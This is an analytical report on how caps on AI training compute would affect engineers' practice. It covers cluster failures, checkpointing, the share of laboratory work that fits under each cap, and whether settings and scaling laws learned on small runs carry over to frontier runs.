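In a large cluster, chips exchange data faster when they are close together. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 16 chips in each rack and 3,072 in each pod, with full network capacity inside a pod. Between pods, capacity was a seventh of what the chips could send at full speed, so engineers had to keep the heaviest traffic local. A 1,000-chip job fits inside one pod and avoids this bottleneck. With 100,000 chips, the network extends over several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages take 7 times as long between racks as within a rack, 15 times as long between larger zones of a data centre, and 30 times as long between buildings.

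Starting the network becomes harder as the cluster grows, because every chip has to find out how to reach the others before training begins. Si and colleagues found that this takes tens of seconds on fewer than 1,000 chips, but that the overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of chips. With Nvidia's standard software, it took more than four minutes on 96,000 chips. Beyond about 64,000 participants, a queue of connection requests overflowed, and some connections were reset without any error message. A legal 2.8-hour run on 100,000 chips could have revealed this fault within minutes, but practice on 10,000 chips would not have.

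ByteDance had run into the start-up problem earlier on a smaller cluster. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a start-up time of 1,047 seconds on 2,048 chips with a common open-source training program. The delay hardly matters when it happens once in a run of several weeks, but it slows down engineers who restart many times a day to test small changes. Under a cap of 10^24, a job on 2,048 chips could run for more than five days, so engineers could keep working on this problem.

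### Slow chips

Chips that train one model together combine their results after every step, so all of them wait for the slowest. Engineers call a slow chip or server a straggler. Suppose one server in a thousand is running slowly at any moment. A job on 125 servers, or 1,000 chips, has an 88% chance of including no stragglers. A job on 12,500 servers will include about a dozen.

Stragglers are hard to find because they produce no error message. In one production study that Lablup cites, they affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed those jobs by about a third on average, so engineers could encounter many stragglers under a cap of 10^24. Stragglers are easier to find with more time. Lablup's operators had no measurements of the speed of individual steps, and they identified slow servers only after noticing that some sessions ran faster than others. Three of the 63 servers accounted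 for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

A very short run gives a team less chance to learn how its cluster behaves. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, which is over two fifths of a 2.8-hour run. Meta also noticed that the speed of Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the midday heat affected the chips. A team needs at least several days of data to recognise a pattern like that.

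### How many interruptions would a permitted run meet?

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on up to 16,384 chips. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If the whole cluster was in use throughout, the job used 21.2 million chip-hours, or about 51,000 per interruption. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have five or six interruptions, a run of 10^25 about 55, and a run of 10^26 about 550. More often than not, a run of 10^23 FLOP would finish without an interruption.

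These figures assume 10^15 useful FLOP/s per chip. At the speed Meta achieved, each run would take two and a half times as many chip-hours, and the expected number of interruptions would rise to about 14, 140 and 1,400.

If interruptions occur on average once every m chip-hours, a run on N chips for T hours has N/m interruptions an hour and NT/m in total. A FLOP cap fixes NT for a given speed per chip, so a run on a larger cluster has the same number of interruptions in less time. A run of 10^25 FLOP is interrupted every two days for nearly four months on 1,000 chips, and every half hour for 28 hours on 100,000 chips.

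The calculation assumes a constant fault rate, which published reports only roughly support. The table converts the rates from several of these reports into the same unit, assuming eight chips per server where a report gives the rate per server.

| Source | Training job | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 51,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Recurring job on about 32,000 chips | 83,000 |
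| Salpekar and colleagues | Estimate for 100,000 chips | 30,000 |
| Wan and colleagues | Dense model on 9,600 chips | 134,000 |
| Wan and colleagues | Sparse model on 9,600 chips | 74,000 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 39,000 |

Over 278,000 chip-hours, these rates give between two and nine interruptions. The 100,000-chip drill described earlier would have about twenty, because that cluster spends over half its time recovering and keeps failing during recovery. The sources count slightly different things, since the ByteDance rates exclude restarts that engineers chose to make, while Lablup counted every failure in the cluster.

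Cluster size does not explain the differences well, since Meta's job on 32,000 chips ran more smoothly than Lablup's on 504. The age of the hardware and the code probably matters more. ByteDance's sparse model had nearly twice as many faults per chip-hour as its dense one on the same kind of cluster, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the many custom code changes that sparse models need. They also saw more failures late in both runs, partly because long use had made the hardware less reliable. A short run would end before those failures, so assuming a constant failure rate probably overstates how many failures it would have.

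Engineers also cause interruptions. Wan and colleagues describe a production job on 1,000 chips that went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept stopping it to change the training method or speed up the code. The job used 240,000 chip-hours, close to the amount for 10^24 FLOP, but its 27 restarts were nearly six times as many as expected at the Llama 3 rate. A team under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore get plenty of practice at restarting if its inspectors let it change the code during a run.

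Software handles most interruptions, however, so engineers get practice from only a few of them. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. At that rate, a team would face such a case about once in 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP and four times in a single run of 10^26. Introducing faults deliberately could provide some of the missing practice. To test a tool that finds faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues introduced about 1,500 failures into jobs on hundreds of chips, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Engineers could practice this way under almost any cap, but only on faults that somebody had thought to introduce.

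### Saving and recovering the work

After an interruption, the software reloads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) and repeats the steps run since it was saved. The share of time lost is roughly (R + τ/2)/M, where M is the average time between interruptions, R is the time needed to restart and τ is the time between checkpoints, as long as M is much larger than R and τ. The formula uses τ/2 because an interruption falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints.

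On 1,000 chips at the Llama 3 rate, the mean time between failures, M, is 51 hours. Lablup measured a median downtime of 3.3 hours when staff restarted jobs by hand, and with a checkpoint every half hour, a run on 1,000 chips would lose 7% of its time this way. On 100,000 chips with a failure every 18 minutes, the next failure would come long before staff had dealt with the first. Even with instant restarts, the job would get through the half hour to its next checkpoint less than one time in five if failures came at random. Methods that work well enough on a small cluster are therefore too slow for a large one, and engineers who had only needed the slow methods would have to learn or build faster ones.

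ByteDance solved part of the problem by storing a checkpoint after every step in the memory of other machines, which slowed training by less than 1%. It also kept a few tested servers ready to replace broken ones. With these and other measures, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

With 100,000 chips, a complete restart after each failure would have left Meta only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, while the others keep training and then help it catch up. This cut the average delay from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. A cluster of 1,000 chips is smaller than one of these groups, so engineers could use it to test the software at small scale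 but would never face the conditions that made it necessary.

Some storage and power problems also depend on cluster size. Lablup's team hit a storage bottleneck at about 60 servers that tests on two to four had not revealed, and five organisations had to compare their data to find the cause. Engineers could still encounter problems like this under a cap of 10^24. They would find it harder to practise handling the power swings that Meta described, in which thousands of chips paused or resumed at once and changed the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s draw less than one megawatt in total, so only a much larger cluster can produce such swings.

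### Silent errors and unstable training

Sometimes a faulty chip keeps running but produces wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. The chips share their results at every step, so one bad result can affect the whole model. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Finding the server responsible for such an error took them between several hours and several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of such cases in ByteDance's clusters.

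These errors are so rare that the height of the cap makes a large difference to whether a run has any. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, or one in every 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, about one in thirteen runs of 10^24 FLOP would have such an error, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would have about eight. Numerical errors of all kinds were roughly twice as frequent on Meta's later 32,000-chip job, but even then only one in every five or six runs of 10^24 FLOP would have one. A 100,000-chip drill is a poor way to learn about these errors, because it would end before anyone had found the cause.

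Training can also go wrong when all the chips work correctly. In a loss spike, the model's prediction error suddenly jumps. The error may come back down by itself, or the spike may ruin the run. Engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, skip the data that seems to have caused the trouble, or change settings such as the learning rate. Choosing among these takes judgement, which a team gains by watching runs for weeks, unless small models can reproduce the same instabilities.

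A long run does not guarantee this experience. Meta saw few loss spikes in the Llama 3 run and never had to correct one. An earlier Meta team had much more trouble with OPT-175B, a 2022 model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a review that found dealing with failures took 56% of that model's training time. A low cap would still permit runs that troublesome, especially for teams with immature tools.

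Planned changes during a long run can also cause problems. Meta increased the batch size twice during the Llama 3 run, changed the data mixture several times, and lengthened the texts in six stages towards the end. ByteDance's engineers had several code failures when they first introduced training on long texts late in a run. Teams can rehearse such changes on smaller models, but the full-size versions need a lot of compute. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, and Meta used about 800 billion tokens for the long-text stages of its 405-billion-weight model. Those stages alone took at least 1.9×10^24 FLOP, almost twice what a cap of 10^24 would allow for a whole run.

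## How much of a frontier laboratory's work already fits under each limit?

Frontier laboratories already do much of their work at small scale. Before a large training run, they train many smaller models to test ideas, and they release smaller models alongside their largest one. A cap would leave this work legal, and the larger its share of a laboratory's present activity, the less the cap would change what engineers do.

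The answer depends on what one counts. Let sᵢ be the compute of run i and wᵢ the weight one gives it. Under a cap C, the permitted share of practice is

share(C) = (sum of wᵢ over runs with sᵢ < C) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over all runs)

If every wᵢ is 1, this is the share of runs. If wᵢ equals sᵢ, it is the share of compute, and if wᵢ is the hours people worked on the run, it is the share of staff time. Research results need a separate count of the useful methods that researchers could have developed within the cap.

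Counting runs, compute or staff time can give very different answers. Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP, 50 runs of 5×10^23 and one run of 10^26 in a year, and its staff spend half their hours preparing and watching the largest run. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow 99.9% of the runs, but these account for only 26% of the compute and 50% of the staff time.

Public data cover the number of released models, total spending on research compute, and the compute behind a set of published methods. Nobody has published figures on staff time, the measure closest to skill.

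### Number of runs

Most known models fall well below the frontier. At least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). By about the same time, between 50 and 100 had passed 10^24, so roughly 70 to 85% of the models above 10^23 would have been legal under a cap of 10^24. Only a few had passed 10^26, starting with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

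The count at 10^25 FLOP is less clear. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) treated 10^25 as the frontier in spring 2024 and found few models there. They confirmed 81 models above 10^23 and listed another 86 that might qualify. Anyone could download the weights of 38 of the confirmed models, and 86% of those 38 had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Many developers of open models were therefore already working under what would become MIRI's cap.

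Epoch AI also compared the training compute of notable models released between 2010 and 2024 with that of the largest run of their time. Models counted as notable if they met criteria such as high citation counts, wide use or record performance. In a typical year, only three of them used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch then projected the numbers to 2030 under three scenarios. In the middle one, 11 of 162 notable models exceed a tenth of the largest run, so a cap at that level would permit 93% of them. The share is 96% in the conservative scenario and 82% in the aggressive one. If the largest run is 5×10^26 FLOP, a tenth of it is 5×10^25, which lies between the EU's threshold and California's.

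A cap at a fixed number of FLOP would forbid more models the later it came into force, because training compute is rising across the whole range of models. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped very few developers in early 2025, but it might stop dozens of projects in 2027. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. When Epoch tested its method on past data, its two-year forecasts missed by about five models on average.

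All these counts leave out many small runs. Of the 324 models above 10^23, Epoch considered 156 notable and could estimate the compute of only 84 of those. It warns that its projections for models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier may therefore be too low by a factor of four or more. It also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, appear as a single entry. The counts omit models that companies never announce and test models that laboratories train and throw away.

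Most of the runs missing from the counts are small, so the true share of legal runs is higher than the counts suggest. For a single laboratory, it is probably close to 100% even under a limit of 10^24. But a count gives an afternoon's test on eight chips the same weight as a three-month run on 100,000 chips, so a team could keep 999 of its 1,000 yearly runs and still lose its only experience of a frontier cluster.

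### Compute spent

Measuring a laboratory's work by spending gives large runs more weight. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Epoch also estimated that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the research and development total.

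One model, GPT-4.5, probably accounts for most of that $500 million. Epoch estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of around $400 million. Even 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.2×10^26 FLOP at the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would probably have forbidden the run.

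OpenAI's other releases were much smaller. Epoch puts GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, the cheaper GPT-4o mini between 10^24 and 10^25, and Sora Turbo, a video generator, between 10^24 and 10^26. A cap of 10^26 would have allowed nearly all of these models, while a cap of 10^25 would have ruled out GPT-4o as well as GPT-4.5. At 10^24, OpenAI could have released none of the models named here. If the treaty had set no lower cap for further training, OpenAI might still have built some of its reasoning models, which took between 1% and 30% as much compute as their base models.

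The other 90% of research and development spending is harder to interpret. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs also took a small share at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's would be about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose compute is uncertain. The two companies spent $216 million and $141 million on research compute over roughly a year, against OpenAI's $5 billion, so the small share does not seem peculiar to very large budgets.

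Denain and Wu point out that experiments' share of spending can differ from their share of FLOP. Chips tend to do less useful work per hour during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug or wait between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs and took 90% of the spending, they would account for only 82% of the FLOP. Spending may be the better measure of skills practised, since engineers learn a lot from working out why a job failed.

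#### Why a total does not show the size of each experiment

The same experiment budget could pay for many small runs or a few large ones. At MIRI's figure of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs would buy 4,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, 450 of 10^25 or 45 of 10^26. A cap just above 10^24 FLOP would permit all of the 10^24 runs and none of the larger ones.

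To spend the whole sum on runs of 10^24, OpenAI would have had to complete about twelve every day, and many more if most experiments were smaller still. Some of the money therefore probably went on larger runs. This is weak evidence, because part of the money also went on work that no training cap restricts. For example, laboratories use finished models to generate synthetic training data, and Denain and Wu include that in research and development.

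They also include models that a company trained but never released, some of which could be as large as anything it sold. A full-scale run that failed or gave disappointing results would count towards the 90% along with the small experiments, even though a cap would forbid such a run.

Even the experiments that stay legal might not continue, because companies run many of them to prepare for one large run. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that a laboratory wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits so much compute. If a cap ruled out the large run, the company would have less reason to pay for the preparation. It might instead use the spare chips for more small experiments, or rent them out. The present share of small-scale work is therefore an imperfect guide to how much would continue under a cap.

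#### What newer data add

Laboratories have far more compute than they did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers' compute at the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to 1.74 million at OpenAI. OpenAI had 386,000 a year earlier. It split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, whereas research and development took nearly three quarters of the spending in 2024. Applying those proportions to the year-end totals suggests that its research capacity roughly tripled in 2025.

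The largest runs may not have grown as fast. Transformer reports Epoch AI's view that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI trained nothing much larger that year, final runs used a smaller share of its research compute than the 10% they used in 2024. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025.

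The explorer does not show what the chips were doing. It expresses the size of a laboratory's entire fleet as the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives that number for OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from the electrical power of their data centres. A fleet of a million H100s would therefore have the same figure whether it was running one job or ten thousand.

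Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 has the same gap. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At least $5.9 billion of this, or 66%, went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Using Claude internally is inference, so the share for training is lower by an unknown amount. Anthropic calls its compute a single shared resource and does not disclose how it is allocated or how large its training runs are.

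### Research results

Published methods are the only kind of work for which anyone has estimated compute item by item. Barnett did this for the 36 pretraining innovations he drew from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated total operations by adding up the compute of every model trained for the paper. He also estimated hardware capacity, the combined speed of the researchers' chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). Some papers gave too little detail, and in a few cases the researchers supplied the numbers privately.

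The totals are small by today's standards. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, used 4×10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about eleven hours. Barnett found that a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

Of the 36 papers on his list, 24 would have fit under a cap of 10^22 FLOP on each paper's total compute, 29 under 10^23, and all 36 under 10^24. The most compute, 3.85×10^23 FLOP, went to a 2024 method for training a model to predict several words ahead instead of one. If the cap applied to individual runs instead, at least as many papers would fit, since a paper that trained many models could exceed the cap in total while every run stayed below it.

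A limit on hardware would rule out different work. Barnett calculated that a limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half of the innovations. He has hardware figures for 23 innovations, of which nine needed more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Eight of those nine, including ZeRO, spread training across many chips or use the chips' memory more efficiently. The largest requirement, about 480,000 TFLOP/s or 480 H100s, belongs to a 2021 paper that combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Meta later used the same three ways of dividing a model for Llama 3.

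By contrast, the 12 papers that used more than 10^22 FLOP mostly concern the model's design, data, size or learning method. A strict FLOP cap would therefore mainly constrain people who design models, while a strict hardware cap would mainly constrain people who run clusters. Neither limit would have had much effect at the heights treaty authors propose. For example, *A Narrow Path* would allow a cluster of 10 million TFLOP/s, about twenty times the largest figure on Barnett's list.

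#### Growth and limitations

Barnett found that, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP required grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. Epoch estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster still, at about 4.6-fold a year.

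If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that use more than negligible compute will need a total of 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might then begin to slow research. It would still restrict research less than these totals suggest, because each total covers several runs and Barnett expects researchers with less compute to use it more carefully. They would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to methods that take less compute to develop.

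The list is a poor picture of a whole laboratory's research. It includes only successes, but researchers may have tried many methods that failed for each one that worked, and papers seldom report the compute used on failures. Barnett also counts the paper that introduced a method and generally leaves out later work to confirm it on larger models, which can take much more compute. A cap of 10^24 would have allowed researchers to invent all 36 innovations but not to test them at frontier scale, which matters if small experiments give misleading results.

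The list also leaves out post-training, where companies have recently used much more compute, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed in secret. These companies work at the largest scale, so their unpublished methods may have needed larger experiments. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, which may be partly because researchers tend to cite their own colleagues. Seven of the 36 came from universities, so even a complete list would reflect the field as a whole, not just frontier laboratories.

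### What fits at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26

The table applies the available data to three possible caps. The spending figures are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that no experiment or unreleased model went over the cap. Only the final runs of released models that exceeded the cap count as forbidden.

| Measure | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
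| Known models above 10^23 FLOP, mid-2025 | About 70–85% fit | No exact count, but more than at 10^24 | All but a few fit |
| OpenAI's research and development compute spending, 2024 | At most about 90% fits | At most slightly over 90% fits | At most about 92% fits |
| Barnett's 36 innovations, as first developed | All fit | All fit | All fit |
| Staff time | No data | No data | No data |

The upper limits on spending barely change between caps of 10^24 and 10^26, because OpenAI's smaller releases cost so little compared with GPT-4.5. The caps differ mainly in their effect on runs of intermediate size, including late tests before a large run, unreleased models, and trials of new methods at a tenth or a hundredth of full scale. If laboratories do few of these runs, a cap of 10^24 preserves nearly as much present practice as one of 10^26, but if the runs take up half the research budget, the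 lower cap eliminates that half. No public source gives the number or cost of these runs.

The evidence is fairly reassuring that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would keep skills in practice. Under that cap, a laboratory like OpenAI in 2024 would have lost one very large run and perhaps some unreleased ones, but kept runs the size of GPT-4o. Under a cap of 10^25, it would also have lost GPT-4o, and its largest legal product would have been about the size of GPT-4o mini. Under a cap of 10^24, its engineers could still have invented new methods, but they could not have built models of the size it usually released.

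The compute a project uses does not reliably show how much staff time it takes. An experiment on a few chips can occupy a researcher for a week, whereas a frontier run may use thousands of times as much compute per person. Meta's engineers seldom had to intervene in the Llama 3 run, so monitoring it may have taken a small part of the company's total effort, and preparing it a great deal more. People also specialise, so a cap that affected 5% of all working hours could still take away nearly all the relevant practice of the few dozen people who keep the largest clusters running.

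A laboratory could estimate the staff share from its own records. Cluster software normally logs who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran, and managers know roughly which teams work on which models. No frontier company has published such figures, even in summary.

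## Do lessons from smaller runs carry over to frontier runs?

AI companies already rely on lessons from small runs, because trying dozens of settings on a model that takes months to train is impractical. If those lessons carry over to large enough runs, engineers under a cap could keep preparing for runs that the cap forbids. The evidence that they carry over is strongest for the training recipe, meaning the model's design, its data and the settings of the training software. There is much less evidence for lessons about operating a large cluster or judging whether an expensive run is going wrong.

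Caps of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP are roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs, so gaps of those sizes are convenient test cases. But most public experiments span these gaps with much smaller runs. If a study compares runs of 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP, applying its result to a step from 10^24 to 10^26 is an extrapolation.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

A scaling law usually has the form

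L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss a model reaches with training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers estimate A and α from their small runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used an E of 1.9 and measured an α of 0.093 for small language models. Suppose a team has the same values, and its largest permitted run uses 10^24 FLOP and ends with a loss of 2.30. The reducible loss, the part above E, is 0.40, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.093), or 0.807. The team would predict a loss of 2.22 at 10^25 FLOP, 2.16 at 10^26 and 2.11 at 10^27.

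A small error in the exponent matters more as the gap widens. If the true α is 0.083, the loss at 10^27 FLOP will be about 2.13, and reaching the predicted 2.11 will take 2.3 times as much compute as planned. With the same error, it would take 1.7 times the planned compute across a 100-fold gap and 1.3 times across a 10-fold gap. An error of 0.01 is quite possible, since one earlier study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a lower exponent of 0.05, at which a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

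A company can forecast a model's loss accurately and still end up with a model it does not want. Transformer reports that many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had predicted GPT-4.5's loss correctly.

### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

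Before training starts, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the initial size of the weights. Good values for a small model can ruin a large one. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If a training step moves all the weights by similar amounts in a coordinated way, the sum changes more in a wider layer. A wide network therefore in effect takes bigger steps at the same learning rate.

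Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, corrected for this with a set of rules called the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. With Adam, a common optimiser, the main rule is

hidden-layer learning rate = base learning rate ÷ m

where m is the width of the large model divided by the width of the small one. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, does not add signals across the width, so its learning rate stays the same. Two further rules reduce the initial output weights and rescale attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. Under these rules the best base learning rate hardly changes with width. Engineers can therefore search for it on a small proxy model and copy it to the large one.

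The largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned a proxy with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, 168 times fewer. Because the large model was 16 times wider, its hidden layers trained at a sixteenth of the proxy's learning rate. The whole search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The resulting model performed comparably to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. Its validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings.

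The comparison was not quite fair, because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and trained with 16-bit numbers, while the muP model used 32-bit ones. The result still supports the method, especially alongside a smaller test on BERT, an earlier language model. In that test, small runs were useful only to someone who knew how to adjust their results. Settings copied without the muP rules made the loss grow out of control, while the same procedure with the rules beat a well-tuned baseline.

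Frontier companies appear to trust such methods. According to Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest xAI used muP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work of Yang and colleagues.

### What later work found about muP

Researchers have since asked why muP works and whether it works well enough. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as the network gets wider, but only for linear networks, which are far simpler than language models.

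Kosson and colleagues found that muP's assumptions fail soon after training starts. The theory assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs much more closely than the weights do, by a factor that grows with width. In their language-model experiments, this factor quickly fell to about one at every width. From then on, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was mainly what let a learning rate tuned at one width work at another. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). When width increases by a factor of m, dividing η by m and multiplying λ by m keeps this value constant. They reproduced most of muP's benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

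Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) offer a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate muP from the standard rules, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate. Under muP, errors in the copied learning rate also did less harm as models got wider, which is encouraging for large gaps in model size. Adding weight decay made the loss easier to predict, but the result became more sensitive to such errors when data grew in step with model size, as it usually does in practice.

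The most direct challenge comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They compared muP with a simpler approach, in which they found the best learning rate for four model sizes up to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula:

learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

The learning rate from the fitted formula clearly beat muP's in models of 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. If a developer splits extra compute evenly between the number of weights (N) and the number of training tokens (D), the formula cuts the learning rate to 52% of its old value when compute grows 10-fold, 27% at 100-fold and 14% at 1,000-fold. An engineer who kept the same learning rate from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would therefore start about seven times too high. That calculation goes far beyond the data, because the 12-billion-weight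 model uses only 1.3 billion of its weights for each token and so took only about 4×10^21 FLOP to train.

Settings may also fail to carry over when more than width changes. In image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that muP performed well when the large model was about as deep as the proxy, but a model with a much deeper section learned poorly, apparently because its steps were too large. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how the best batch size changes with scale, and leaves batch size out of its method.

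These disputes do only limited damage to the case for transfer, because Zhou and colleagues reject muP in favour of another method that also relies on small runs. The rules are also public and mostly short. A team that had spent years under a cap could look them up, so recipe design depends less on continuous practice than does work that engineers learn mainly by doing. But the team would lack a recent check that the rules still held at full size for the models it had developed in the meantime.

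### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Teams training large models had reported instabilities that did not appear in smaller models with the same settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that a higher learning rate would make these instabilities appear in small models too. They trained models from a few million to 4.8 billion weights at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. For each size, they averaged how far the final loss at each learning rate exceeded the best loss, counting a failed run as no better than an untrained model.

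Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two known failures in small models this way. In one, the scores that attention uses to relate words grow so large that the model relates each word to only one other. Another team had solved this problem in an image model with 22 billion weights by normalising the numbers that produce the scores. The same fix worked in the small models, and let one with 1.2 billion weights train at the highest learning rate. In the other failure, the model's raw outputs drift towards very large negative values late in training. Wortsman and colleagues produced this in a model with 2.4 million weights and fixed it with a penalty that developers of a much larger model had used.

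The researchers also used smaller runs to predict a failure. Every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged, so they plotted that score against model size and extended the curve. They predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would fail at a learning rate of 0.01 without the fix. They trained one, and it diverged with a score close to the prediction.

The main weakness of this evidence is that someone had already seen both failures in a large model, so Wortsman and colleagues knew what to look for. During a long pause, nobody would discover new failures at frontier scale. Wortsman and colleagues did find one new problem from trends across model sizes alone. Gradients, which the optimiser uses to work out how to change each weight, shrank as models grew and approached a tiny constant that the optimiser adds to avoid dividing by zero. Once gradients fell below that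 constant, the weights would barely change. Reducing the constant from 10^(−8) to 10^(−15) improved their largest model.

Their experiments cover slow divergence but not loss spikes. Other research they review links spikes to steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss. Training often recovers because the spike moves the weights to a flatter region. Several teams stopped the spikes by making the optimiser discount old gradients faster. Kalra and Barkeshli later traced another instability to an embedding layer that learns too slowly, and removed it by raising that layer's learning rate.

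### Where small runs have misled people

The best-known error is in a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later researchers traced Kaplan's result partly to the small size of his team's test models. The two rules are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested, and Chinchilla's is more efficient only at larger scales. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, typical for notable models in 2023, following Kaplan's rule would have taken an estimated 3.7 times as much compute.

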